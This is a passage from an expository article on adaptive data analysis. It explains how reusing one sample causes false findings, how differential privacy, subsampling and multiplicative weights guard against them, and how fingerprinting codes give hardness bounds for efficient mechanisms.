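# Reusing data without false findings: what efficient algorithms can guarantee and what unlimited computing power adds

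## Reusing one sample, and two places to limit computing power

Adaptive data analysis is the study of what happens when people ask a series of questions about one data sample and choose each question based on earlier answers. The field lies between statistics and theoretical computer science. Most practical data work is adaptive. A researcher looks at summary figures before choosing a model, an engineer tunes a program against the same test set for months, and one study of a public dataset prompts the next. The textbook guarantees (p-values, confidence intervals) assume that the analyst fixed the analysis before looking at the data. When that assumption fails, the analyst can arrive at a finding that is true of the sample but not of the population.

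Statisticians have known for decades that reusing data can produce false findings. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe a simulation that David Freedman published in 1983. He fitted a regression to variables unrelated to the outcome, dropped those that looked insignificant, and refitted the regression on the rest. The second fit wrongly reported significant relationships. A general theory came much later, when Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, asked how many adaptively chosen questions an algorithm can answer correctly from n data points. The answer depends on how much computing the parties can do, which is unusual for a question in statistics.

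### The game

The theory describes a game between two players, a mechanism and an analyst. The mechanism is an algorithm that holds the data (older papers call it the oracle), and the analyst is the person or program that chooses the questions. The data come from an unknown probability distribution D over a domain X of possible data points. For example, X might contain every record that a hospital's admission form allows. If d bits describe one point, X has 2^d members, and d = log2|X| is the dimension of the data.

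The mechanism receives a sample S of n independent draws from D, but the analyst never sees S. The game then runs for k rounds. In round j the analyst sends a query q_j, which may depend on all earlier answers, and the mechanism replies with a number a_j.

Each query is a statistical query, a function q that assigns every possible data point a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer is the average of that value over the distribution D, written q(D). For the share of the population with diabetes, q is 1 on records with diabetes and 0 on the others. For a classifier's accuracy, q is 1 where the classifier gets the label right and 0 elsewhere. Michael Kearns introduced this model in 1993, and it gives up little generality. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) notes that almost all natural machine-learning algorithms can be translated into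 a sequence of such queries.

The mechanism wins if |a_j − q_j(D)| ≤ α in all k rounds, where the tolerance α is a small constant, say 0.1. A mechanism is accurate for k queries if it wins with high probability against every analyst and on every distribution. The question is how fast k can grow with n.

That definition judges answers by their accuracy on the distribution. If the mechanism only had to describe its own sample, it could report sample averages forever and never err. The definition also covers every analyst on every distribution, including an analyst who already knows D, and in Hardt and Ullman's version of the game the adversary picks D. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives the reason for this requirement, which may seem too strict because nobody queries data about a population they fully understand. The mechanism should work inside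 any exploratory workflow, with no assumptions about how the analyst picks the next query.

### Queries that the analyst fixes in advance

The obvious mechanism answers a query q with the sample average q(S), the mean of q over the n sample points. This works very well when the analyst chooses all k queries before the sample is drawn.

Take one such query. The values q(x_1), …, q(x_n) are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean q(D), and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that their average strays:

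Pr[ |q(S) − q(D)| > α ] ≤ 2·exp(−2α²n).

By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure among k events is at most the sum of their separate chances. The sample average therefore loses the game with probability at most 2k·exp(−2α²n). For fixed α, this bound tends to zero whenever log k grows more slowly than n, which is what the notation k = 2^o(n) means. A sample size n of order (log k)/α² is enough for k queries. With 1,000 points and α = 0.1, the bound is 2k·e^(−20), which stays below 1% for up to about 2.4 million queries.

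The argument requires the query to be independent of the sample, because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a function chosen without reference to S. If q_2 depends on a_1, which depends on S, the inequality no longer applies to q_2.

One safe fix is to stop reusing data by splitting the sample into k equal parts and using a different part for each query. Each query is then evaluated on fresh points, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again, with n/k in place of n. But with 1,000 points, α = 0.1 and the same 1% allowance, this guarantees accuracy for only three queries.

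### A vote that fits the noise

A small example shows how inaccurate the plain sample average can be when queries are adaptive, even though the analyst in it behaves sensibly.

Each data point has k yes/no attributes and a yes/no label, all independent fair coin flips, so the attributes don't help predict the label. The analyst, who does not know this, asks k queries of the form "how often does attribute j agree with the label?" The true answer to each is 50%, but the sample averages scatter a little around it. For each attribute, the analyst records a sign s_j, which is +1 if the reported agreement is at least 50% and −1 otherwise. The analyst then builds a classifier in which every attribute votes on the label, with its vote reversed if s_j = −1, and the majority decides. The last query is how often this classifier is right.

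The vote is right half the time on the distribution, because a fresh point's attributes are coin flips independent of its label. The sample average is different. For sample point i, let z_ij be +1 if attribute j agrees with the label and −1 if it disagrees. These n·k signs are independent and fair. The vote is right on point i exactly when the margin M_i = Σ_j s_j·z_ij is positive.

Look first at a single attribute. The sum of z_ij over the n points is a random walk of n steps, whose distance from zero averages about √(2n/π). The analyst chose s_j so that s_j times this sum is never negative. Its average is therefore √(2n/π), which the n points share equally, so each term s_j·z_ij has mean √(2/(πn)) where an honest coin would have mean 0. This bias is tiny, but it has the same direction for every attribute. Across k attributes the mean of the margin is k·√(2/(πn)), while its standard deviation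 is only about √k. By the normal approximation,

Pr[M_i > 0] ≈ Φ( √(2k/(πn)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For k = n this is Φ(0.80), or about 79%. The mechanism reports a classifier with 79% accuracy, and the classifier is worthless.

Only the last answer is far from the truth. With n = k = 1,000, the first thousand answers miss the truth by 1.3 percentage points on average, and the chance that any of them misses by more than 10 points is below one in 200,000. The large error in the last answer comes from adding up a thousand small errors whose signs the analyst has learned. At k = n/10 the formula already gives 60%, the limit for α = 0.1. For small k/n the excess over one half is close to (1/π)·√(k/n). This is the source of the general rate for adaptive queries, on which the error of the sample average grows like √(k/n), compared with √((log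 k)/n) on fixed queries.

Several papers use variants of this example. Dwork and colleagues do the same calculation for normally distributed attributes. In Smith's version, the analyst discards every attribute that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of the rest, which still reaches 67% at k = n. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) adapted that version to attack the public leaderboards of data-science competitions, where entrants see how well their predictions score against hidden labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that did no worse than chance, and submits their majority vote. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 hidden labels, of which 4,000 determined the leaderboard. The final submission's leaderboard score was far higher than its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels, which stayed at chance. Blum and Hardt also proved that the gain is of order √(k/n)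 even when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, so rounding the scores lightly does not prevent the attack.

Smith describes an attack that needs only two queries when answers are not rounded. The analyst designs the first query so that the low-order digits of its sample average encode the entire sample. The second query is 1 on the points of the sample and 0 elsewhere. Its sample average is 1, but its true average is near 0 if the distribution is spread over many points.

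Rounding does rule out that trick, and it also limits the harm that adaptive queries can do. Suppose the mechanism rounds each sample average to the nearest multiple of α, so that an answer can take at most b = 1/α + 1 values. The possible courses of the conversation then form a tree that branches at each answer. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses, this tree depends on how the analyst would respond to possible answers and not on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to every query in it. Rounding moves an answer by at most α/2, so the answer is within α of the true value whenever the sample average is within α/2 of it. For one query, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the sample average misses this margin by 2·exp(−α²n/2). The tree holds at most b^k queries, so the union bound gives a failure probability of at most 2·b^k·exp(−α²n/2),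 which is small as long as k is below a certain constant fraction of n. The rounded sample average therefore stays accurate for a number of adaptive queries proportional to n, and the majority vote shows that it can't handle more than that.

### Efficient, unbounded, information-theoretic

Better mechanisms exist, but some are very slow. Hardt and Ullman call a mechanism efficient if it answers each query in time polynomial in n, d and the size of the query written as a circuit. An unbounded mechanism has no limit on its running time. For example, it can step through every point of the domain, which has about 10^30 points when d = 100. A result is information-theoretic if it holds for every algorithm, regardless of running time, and doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. The Hoeffding calculation above is an example.

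Efficient algorithms do worse than computationally unbounded ones only when the dimension d is large enough. If the sample size n is much greater than 2^d, the sample contains each possible point in nearly the right proportion, so its averages are accurate for all queries at once, adaptive or not. Hardness results therefore need d to grow faster than log n, which Hardt and Ullman describe as a mild requirement.

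To prove that no efficient algorithm can do something, researchers in this field borrow from cryptography. Three of its basic objects recur.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. An efficient algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but given f(x) for a random x, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to the same value. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes. Computers can multiply them quickly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the factors from the product. An algorithm with unlimited computing power can invert any one-way function by trying every input.

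Private-key encryption lets two parties who share a secret key exchange messages that an outsider cannot read. It uses three efficient algorithms to generate a key, encrypt a message under that key and decrypt the result. The encryption is secure if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1, even if it can first request encryptions of messages it chooses. A computational assumption lets the parties reuse one short key for many messages. Without such an assumption, they can still have perfect secrecy if the key is as long as all the messages together.

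A pseudorandom generator is an efficient method that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. The limit to efficient tests is essential here too, because an unbounded test can run through all the seeds and check whether the string is among the outputs. A seed of s bits gives at most 2^s outputs, a vanishing share of all strings of a much greater length, so a truly random string is very unlikely to be one of them.

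If any one of these three objects exists, so do the other two. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would settle a famous open question by showing that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Given f(x), it is easy to check whether a proposed input maps to it, so if P equalled NP, it would also be easy to find such an input, and no function would be one-way. P ≠ NP is not known to imply that one-way functions exist, because it only guarantees that some instances are hard, whereas a one-way function has to be hard to invert on almost all random inputs. Cryptographers nonetheless regard the existence of one-way functions as about the weakest assumption their field can work with.

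### Limiting the mechanism, limiting the analyst

A polynomial-time limit can apply to either the mechanism or the analyst. Limiting the mechanism makes its task harder because it removes strategies for protecting the data, while limiting the analyst makes that task easier because it removes attacks. Cryptography can help either side against a limited opponent. An analyst can use encryption to hide part of a query from an efficient mechanism, and a deterministic mechanism can use a pseudorandom generator to look random to an efficient analyst.

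The number of queries a mechanism can answer depends on its computing power. Differential privacy, which restricts how much the distribution of the answers may change when one data point changes, yields an efficient mechanism that answers about n² queries and a mechanism with unlimited computing power that answers exponentially many, provided the dimension is not too large. If one-way functions exist, an analyst can use encryption to defeat every efficient mechanism after about n² queries. Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved this bound with an analyst who is also efficient, so a promise that all analysts run in polynomial time would not let an efficient mechanism answer more than about n² queries.

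The number of queries a mechanism can answer without using randomness depends on the analyst's computing power. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) that if pseudorandom generators exist, an efficient deterministic mechanism can answer about n² queries from an efficient analyst. If the analyst has unlimited computing power and the domain is large enough, every deterministic mechanism fails after about n queries, up to a logarithmic factor, however much computing time the mechanism has.

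The two limits are easy to confuse, partly because papers do not always word them consistently. Hardt and Ullman's introduction requires accuracy only against efficient analysts, while their formal definition requires it against every adversary. Their impossibility theorem holds under either reading, because the analyst who carries out their attack is efficient. But a positive result that holds against efficient analysts may not hold against unbounded ones. For deterministic mechanisms, the guarantee covers n² queries from an efficient analyst but only n from an unbounded one.

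## 2010–2016: a fast method for n² queries and a slow one for exponentially many

Rounded sample averages stay accurate for a number of adaptive queries proportional to n. The first mechanisms to exceed that limit came from research on privacy. A hospital that lets outsiders query its records wants to release statistics about its patients as a group while revealing almost nothing about any one of them. Revealing so little about each data point also guards against false findings, because an analyst can overfit only by choosing a query that suits the particular points in the sample. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, credit the computer scientist Frank McSherry with suggesting this connection in 2008 or earlier. Dwork and colleagues turned it into a theorem, which they first circulated in 2014.

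### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two samples S and S′ that differ in one data point and every set R of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ R] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, replacing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105. δ, usually tiny, allows for rare outcomes where the factor is larger. The probabilities come from the algorithm's own random choices, so an algorithm that reports exact sample averages can't qualify. One changed record might move its answer from 0.412 to 0.413, and 0.412 would then have probability 1 under S and 0 under S′.

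Whatever someone calculates from a private output, without going back to the data, is just as private as the output. So if an analyst sees the sample only through private answers, their choice of the next query is also private with respect to the sample, even though nobody knows their strategy.

Privacy also degrades slowly as an analyst receives more answers. In the worst case, k answers that are each ε-private are only kε-private together. But if we tolerate a small δ, the total loss is only about ε√k for small ε, because the losses from separate answers partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. This holds even when each query depends on earlier answers. The n² in this section comes from this square root.

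### Why private answers hold for the population

The basic argument, which Bassily and colleagues give in a few lines, compares a sample point with a fresh one. Treat the mechanism and the analyst as one algorithm W that takes the sample S and outputs a query q. Pick a sample point x_i, draw a new point x′ from the distribution D, and let S_i be the sample with x′ in place of x_i. If W is (ε, δ)-private, q has nearly the same distribution whether W runs on S or on S_i. The expected value of q(x_i) is therefore nearly the same in both cases. But when W runs on S_i it never sees x_i, so x_i is a fresh draw as far as q is concerned, and the expected value of q(x_i) is that of q(D). Averaging over all n points gives

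|E[q(S)] − E[q(D)]| ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ,

which is about ε + δ when ε is small.

This only bounds an average for a single query. A mechanism could still occasionally make a large error, and it has k chances to do so. Bassily and colleagues address this with a thought experiment about a "monitor", an algorithm with access to the true distribution. Suppose the mechanism gives some answer with an error above α in more than a fraction β of conversations. The monitor simulates about 1/β conversations, each on its own independent sample, and outputs the query with the largest error across all of them, along with its conversation number. With probability above one half, at least one simulated conversation contains a bad answer, so the monitor's query has a large expected error. The mechanism's answers are close to its sample averages, so the query must have quite different averages on its sample and on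 the distribution.

But the monitor is also private. Changing one data point affects only one simulated conversation, so ε doesn't grow with the number of conversations. The fresh-point argument, extended to many samples, then shows that the query the monitor picks must have similar averages on its sample and on the distribution, which is a contradiction.

The resulting theorem assumes that the mechanism is (α/64, αβ/32)-private over the whole conversation and that, with probability at least 1 − αβ/16, all its answers lie within α/8 of the sample averages. All k answers then lie within α of the true averages with probability at least 1 − β.

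Dwork and colleagues had reached a first version of this theorem by another route, one query at a time. One of their proofs uses Bayes' rule. The factor by which an output y changes the probability of a particular sample equals the factor by which that sample changes the probability of y, and privacy keeps the second factor under control. For δ = 0 they get a bound almost as good as Hoeffding's inequality for a query fixed in advance:

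Pr[ |q(S) − q(D)| > ε ] ≤ 6·exp(−ε²n).

The √k rate for combining answers requires δ > 0, and in that case their theorem needed δ to be roughly (β/k)^(1/α). That δ is far smaller than αβ, and it made the final sample sizes larger.

*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (2019) gives a proof that doesn't use a monitor. After the conversation ends, the proof redraws the sample from its conditional distribution given everything said. The redrawn sample and the conversation have the same joint distribution as the original sample and the conversation, so the answers are also close to the redrawn sample's averages. The answers are fixed while the sample varies, so each must be close to the expected sample average over the redraws. Privacy implies that this expectation is close to q(D).

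### The fast method

It remains to find a mechanism that is private and also accurate on its sample. The simplest one adds normally distributed noise to each sample average:

a_j = q_j(S) + N(0, σ²).

Changing one data point moves q_j(S) by at most 1/n. An observer who tries to tell S from S′ by an answer would look at the ratio of two normal densities whose means are 1/n apart. The logarithm of this ratio is itself normally distributed, with standard deviation 1/(nσ) and a much smaller mean of 1/(2n²σ²). Over k answers the logarithms add up, and the standard deviation of the total is √k/(nσ). The whole conversation is therefore private with

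ε ≈ √k/(nσ),

up to a factor of about √log(1/δ).

The theorem asks for ε of order α, so σ must be about √k/(αn). Accuracy on the sample asks for σ to be no larger than about α. Both are possible only if √k/(αn) ≤ α, which gives

n ≈ √k/α².

For a constant α, the noise has a standard deviation of about √k/n, which stays below a constant until k reaches about n². These estimates leave out small logarithmic factors. For example, the largest of k draws of normal noise is about √(2·ln k) times the standard deviation.

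Dwork and colleagues first proved that a sample size n of order √k·(log k)^(3/2)/α^(5/2) is enough, and Bassily and colleagues improved this to √k/α² up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on α can't be improved, since even one query needs about 1/α² data points. Each answer takes only slightly longer to compute than a sample average.

The noise works by spoiling the analyst's knowledge of signs. The majority vote relies on the signs of deviations from 50% that are only about 1/(2√n) in size. If the noise is much larger, the reported sign is only a little better than a coin flip. Repeating the earlier calculation with noise, and assuming that nσ² is large, the reported accuracy of the worthless classifier exceeds one half by about

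√k/(2πnσ).

To keep this excess below α, σ must be at least √k/(2παn). Defending against this one attack therefore requires as much noise as the theorem prescribes, up to a constant factor.

### What 10,000 data points buy

With n = 10,000, α = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure allowed, splitting the sample into separate parts guarantees accuracy for 23 adaptive queries. The plain sample average fails against the majority vote after about 1,000 queries. If we ignore constants and logarithms, n = √k/α² gives k = n²α⁴, or 10,000 queries.

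The voting example shows the effect of the noise at this size. If the analyst asks about 5,000 attributes, the mechanism would report 71% accuracy for the final classifier without noise, but reports about 55% on average with noise of standard deviation 0.02. With this noise, all 5,001 answers are within 0.1 of the truth with probability about 98%.

A guarantee has to cover every attack, not just the one in that calculation, and the constants in the proof are much worse. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the theorem of Bassily and colleagues requires ε to be about 0.0016 and the answers to lie within 0.0125 of the sample averages. With 10,000 points, making even one answer that private takes noise with a standard deviation of nearly 0.1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at this sample size, but it is useful for showing how the bound grows with n. Later analyses improved on it, and *Generalization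 in the Face of Adaptivity* (2021) gives explicit constants with which Gaussian noise beats sample splitting at reasonable sample sizes.

Experiments also give some support for this sample size. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records (set aside for testing). Each record had 10,000 attributes, none related to the label. The analyst picked 500 attributes that appeared correlated with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. Reusing the holdout set in the ordinary way gave an estimated accuracy of over 63%, although the classifier's true accuracy was 50%. The researchers then gave the analyst access to the holdout set only through a mechanism that returned the training-set average when the holdout average was close to it, and otherwise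 returned the holdout average with Gaussian noise. The overfitting disappeared, even though they used less noise than their proof required.

### Subsampling as a source of noise

Blanc (2023) proved in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* that answering each query from a small random part of the sample provides enough noise, without adding any from a designed distribution. To answer a query q, the mechanism draws m points at random from the sample. For each point x, it records a yes with probability q(x) and a no otherwise, then reports the share of yeses. With m of order (log k)/α², this is accurate for k adaptive queries if n is about √k/α², again up to logarithmic factors.

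Each query uses only about n/√k of the points, or about 100 for 10,000 queries on 10,000 points. The average of so few votes fluctuates by up to 0.05, which is comparable to the noise the Gaussian method would add and explains why the two methods match. Blanc's proof bounds how much the answers reveal about the sample, measured by the mutual information between them. For N single votes in total, this is at most 4N/n.

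Subsampling is not differentially private with parameters strong enough for the earlier theorem, because a vote can depend entirely on one person's record, even if it rarely does. So differential privacy is sufficient for answering n² queries but not necessary. Blanc's result also applies to analyses that output a category, where adding noise has no clear meaning, and to procedures such as stochastic gradient descent that already work on random subsets.

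### The slow method

The fast method uses up some privacy with every answer. In *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis*, Hardt and Rothblum (2010) gave a mechanism that uses up privacy only on queries whose answers differ substantially from its predictions. They designed it to answer questions about a confidential database, and the theorem linking privacy to accuracy on the distribution later made it useful for adaptive data analysis.

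The mechanism, known as private multiplicative weights, keeps a guess h at what the data look like. The guess is a probability distribution that gives a weight h(x) to every point x in the domain, whether or not x occurs in the sample. One simple version works as follows.

1. At the start, every point has the same weight, 1/|X|.
2. When a query q arrives, the mechanism computes the guess's answer, q(h) = Σ h(x)·q(x), and a noisy sample average.
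3. If the two differ by at most α/2, it answers q(h) and leaves the weights alone.
4. Otherwise it answers with the noisy sample average and corrects the weights. If q(h) was too high, it multiplies each h(x) by exp(−η·q(x)), where η is a small step size. If q(h) was too low, it multiplies by exp(+η·q(x)). It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the first query is for the share of people with diabetes, which is stored as one bit in each record. The uniform guess is 50%. If the sample average is 20%, a correction with η = 0.3 multiplies the weight of every record with diabetes by 0.74, and the guess falls to 43%. The correction also helps with later queries that involve diabetes.

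### Why corrections are rare

The number of corrections has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of queries. To see this, measure how far the guess is from the sample by the relative entropy

Φ = Σ S(x)·ln( S(x)/h(x) ),

where S(x) is the share of sample points equal to x. Φ is never negative, and for the uniform starting weights it is at most ln|X|.

Now suppose that the noise stays below α/4. The mechanism then corrects the weights only if q(h) misses q(S) by at least γ = α/4. Take the case where q(h) is too high. The correction replaces h(x) by h(x)·exp(−η·q(x))/Z, where Z is the sum that rescales the weights, so Φ falls by exactly −η·q(S) − ln Z. Because e^(−t) ≤ 1 − t + t²/2 for t ≥ 0, and ln(1 + u) ≤ u, we have ln Z ≤ −η·q(h) + η²/2. The fall in Φ is therefore at least

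η·(q(h) − q(S)) − η²/2 ≥ ηγ − η²/2,

which equals γ²/2 for η = γ. When q(h) is too low, the same calculation works with 1 − q in place of q. Since Φ starts at no more than ln|X| and can't go below zero, there are at most 2·ln|X|/γ² = 32·ln|X|/α² corrections. As ln|X| is about 0.7·d, that is a number of order d/α².

In all other rounds the answer is q(h), which anyone could work out from the earlier queries and answers. The only new information from the data is that this guess was close enough, and the noise in the comparison hides any one data point's influence on that result. Hardt and Rothblum therefore count privacy loss only for the corrections, not for each of the k queries.

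The required sample size follows from the formula for the fast method, with d/α² in place of k. The noise must be about √(d/α²)/(αn) = √d/(α²n). It has to stay below a fraction of α in all k comparisons, and for the type of noise in this mechanism the largest of k draws is about log k times the typical size. This leads to

n ≈ √d·(log k)/α³,

which is the bound that Bassily and colleagues prove, up to logarithmic factors in 1/α. For constant α, the mechanism can answer about exp(n/√d) queries, with some constant in the exponent. The condition that n exceed √d is not a weakness of this particular method, since Steinke and Ullman showed that even unbounded mechanisms face it once k is large enough.

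For queries fixed in advance, (log k)/α² points are enough. For adaptive queries, √d/α times as many are now enough, rather than exponentially more. But this factor matters at ordinary sample sizes. With d = 100, α = 0.1 and n = 10,000, and again ignoring constants, the formula gives log k = 1, so the slow method is useless, while the fast one might answer 10,000 queries. With a million points, the formula gives log k = 100, or about 10^43 queries, compared with 10^8 for the fast method.

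This method is slow when the domain is large. Computing q(h) means adding up one term for each point of the domain, and a correction changes every weight, so the time per query grows at least in proportion to |X| = 2^d. For d = 20 there are about a million weights, which is no problem. For d = 100, a computer that handled 10^18 weights per second would need about 40,000 years for one query.

### Short transcripts instead of noise

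If the mechanism rarely consults the data, its answers hold for the population for a more direct reason, which requires neither noise nor privacy. In their paper on holdout reuse, Dwork and colleagues count the possible conversations. This generalizes the argument behind the tree of rounded answers: if an algorithm has at most N possible outputs, and each fixed output has a bad event of probability at most p, then the bad event for the output actually produced occurs with probability at most N·p. Only corrections add branches here, whereas every answer did in the earlier tree.

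Their mechanism is a noise-free version of the Median Mechanism, which Aaron Roth and Tim Roughgarden designed in 2010. It begins with a list of all possible datasets of about (log k)/α² points from the domain. For any k queries, at least one of these small datasets has nearly the same averages as the real sample. When a query arrives, the mechanism computes its average on every dataset still on the list and takes the median. If the median is close to the sample average, the mechanism answers with the median. Otherwise it answers with the rounded sample average and removes all datasets whose averages are too far from this answer. This removes at least half of the list, because the median is too far off and half of the datasets have averages at least as far off in the same direction. The list starts with about |X|^((log k)/α²) datasets and one good dataset always survives, so the list can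 halve at most about d·(log k)/α² times.

Someone who knows the analyst's strategy can replay the whole conversation from a record of the corrections alone. The first query is known. Its answer is the median, unless the record lists a correction, and the answer determines the second query, and so on. Each entry takes log k bits for the position of the query and about log(1/α) bits for the rounded answer. The full record has

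b ≈ (d·(log k)/α²)·(log k + log(1/α))

bits, so at most 2^b conversations are possible. Hoeffding's inequality covers the k queries in each of them. By the union bound, the chance that any query's sample average strays from the true average by a fixed fraction of α is at most 2^b·2k·exp(−cα²n) for a constant c. This is small once n is well above d·(log k)²/α⁴, up to a logarithmic factor in 1/α. For constant α, the mechanism can answer about exp(√(n/d)) queries.

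Dwork and colleagues note that a noise-free version of multiplicative weights would do better. It makes only about d/α² corrections, which removes one factor of log k and raises the number of queries to about exp(n/d). Private multiplicative weights can answer more, about exp(n/√d), but unlike these two mechanisms it needs random noise. The guarantees of the two noise-free mechanisms are useful only when n is larger than d, so they don't conflict with the limit of about n queries for deterministic mechanisms on very large domains. Both are also at least as slow as the private version, since the list of small datasets is even longer than the list of weights.

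A short record is not necessarily private, because even a few bits can reveal a fact about one person, which differential privacy forbids. Nor does privacy limit the length of an output. The holdout paper covers both private and short outputs with a quantity called max-information, the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output can raise the probability of a particular sample. If the max-information is v bits, a bad event is at most 2^v times as likely as it would be for an independent sample. These bounds add up over successive steps, so an analyst can mix private steps with steps that have short outputs.

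### Can an efficient mechanism pass n²?

Bassily and colleagues point out that no differentially private mechanism can manage with a much smaller sample than either the fast or the slow method needs, so a better bound would require a weaker kind of stability or a different idea.

The slow method is slow because it has to average each new query over all 2^d points. Storing the weights of those points takes little memory. They depend only on the queries that caused corrections and the direction of each correction, so a list of about d/α² queries with their directions describes them all. The weight of any single point is easy to compute from this list, up to a common factor. Huh (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, uses a related method to estimate averages of this kind quickly when the data are close to a known distribution. For arbitrary data, Dwork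 and colleagues asked whether any efficient algorithm could do what the slow method does, or even answer more than n² queries.

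## 2014–2015: recovering the hidden sample from accurate answers

Hardt and Ullman proved a limit of about n³ for efficient mechanisms in 2014, and Steinke and Ullman lowered it to n² a year later. Both results assume that one-way functions exist. In both proofs, the analyst uses the mechanism's accurate answers to work out which data points are in the sample, then asks about something the sample misrepresents. If the mechanism works only from the query's values on its sample, the analyst can recover the sample without cryptography.

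### Natural mechanisms

Hardt and Ullman call a mechanism natural if it gives the same answer to any two queries that agree on every sample point or, if it is randomized, draws both answers from the same distribution. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) states more directly that the answer depends only on the n numbers q(x_1), …, q(x_n). A natural mechanism can do any calculation with these numbers, add noise and keep a record of earlier queries, but it can't evaluate a query at a point outside its sample.

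The plain sample average, the rounded average, the average with Gaussian noise, and subsampling are all natural. Private multiplicative weights is not, because it averages every query over the whole domain.

That difference decides who can survive the attack. The analyst's distribution is uniform on the numbers 1 to N, where N = 2000n. A mechanism that evaluated each query at all N points and reported the average would be exactly right every time, without any sample. A natural mechanism has to infer the average from n values. What it lacks is information, so the attack defeats it even if it has unlimited computing power, and the proof relies on no unproved assumption. Encrypting the queries extends the attack to every efficient mechanism. (The stricter limit on deterministic mechanisms comes from a different attack, by Cohen and colleagues.)

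A domain of 2000n points is small enough that multiplicative weights could run on it in polynomial time and, for large n, answer far more than n² queries. The quadratic limit on natural mechanisms therefore comes from their being natural.

### Tracing pirated copies

The tool for recovering the sample comes from copyright protection. Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, asked how a distributor can trace an illegal copy to the customers who made it. Suppose a film company produces two nearly identical versions of every scene, version 0 and version 1, and sells each customer a different combination. Each customer's copy of a film with ℓ scenes then carries a different ℓ-bit codeword, which identifies the customer if they leak their copy.

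Several customers can do better by comparing their copies. Where the copies differ, the pirates know that the scene carries a mark, and they can use either version. Where all their copies agree, they can't detect a mark, so they leave the scene unchanged. Under the marking assumption, if every pirate has the same bit in some position, the pirated copy has that bit too. A fingerprinting code consists of a way to generate codewords and a tracing algorithm. The algorithm must, with high probability, name at least one pirate from any copy that obeys the marking assumption, and it must almost never name an innocent customer.

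Peikert, shelat and Smith's *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting* describes Boneh and Shaw's basic code, which shows how such a weak assumption can be enough. With five customers, the code has four groups of scenes. In group 1 only customer 1 gets version 1, in group 2 customers 1 and 2 do, and so on up to group 4, where everyone except customer 5 gets it. The company shuffles the scenes into a secret order. If customer 3 is innocent, the pirates can't distinguish group 2 from group 3, because only customer 3's copy differs between them. The pirated film then has about the same share of version 1 scenes in both groups, so a clear difference is evidence against customer 3. The share is 0% in group 1 unless customer 1 took part, and 100% in group 4 unless customer 5 did. If neither did, the share must rise somewhere in between.

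For c pirates, this code needs about c³ scenes. *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes* (Gábor Tardos, 2003) reduced the length to about c² times the logarithm of n/ε, where n is the number of customers and ε is the allowed error probability. Peikert and colleagues proved that no code can do substantially better than c², but the constants have improved since. By the formula that Blayer and Tassa attribute to Tardos's original code in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, tracing 25 pirates among a million customers takes about 1.3 million scenes if the chance of accusing anyone innocent must stay below one in a thousand. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues, 2011) needed 109,585 scenes for the same task.

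### Customers become data points

In *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, first presented in 2014, Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2018) applied fingerprinting codes to data by treating each pirate's codeword as a record in a database and the published averages as the pirated copy. Accurate averages then identify a record, so an algorithm that publishes them can't be differentially private.

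In adaptive data analysis, the N customers correspond to the N possible data points, and the pirates to the n points in the sample. Each scene is a query, whose value at point i is the bit in customer i's copy. The mechanism's answers, rounded to 0 or 1, make up the pirated film. Like the pirates, who see only their own copies, a natural mechanism receives only the bits of its sample points. If those bits are all 1, the sample average is 1, and any answer close to it rounds to 1. The answers therefore satisfy the marking assumption, and the tracing algorithm identifies a point in the sample.

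But a fingerprinting code can guarantee finding only one pirate. As Laarhoven and colleagues point out, the pirates can sacrifice one member by releasing that person's copy unaltered. The released film then contains no trace of the others, so no algorithm could tell them from innocent customers.

Hardt and Ullman therefore ran one code after another. In each round, the analyst draws a fresh code for all N points and asks its roughly n² queries (up to logarithmic factors, and with a large constant because N is 2000n). The tracing algorithm then identifies one sample point. Every later query has the value 0 at that point, so its bits no longer affect the answers and the next round has to expose a different one. After n − 500 rounds, and about n·n² = n³ queries in total, at most 500 sample points are still hidden.

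### Accuracy on the distribution

This argument has a gap, which explains the 500. The tracing algorithm works if the answers fit the sample, but the mechanism only has to be accurate on the distribution. Hardt and Ullman can't assume that its answers also fit the sample, because their theorem covers all accurate mechanisms, including those that depart from the sample average by design, as the Gaussian method does.

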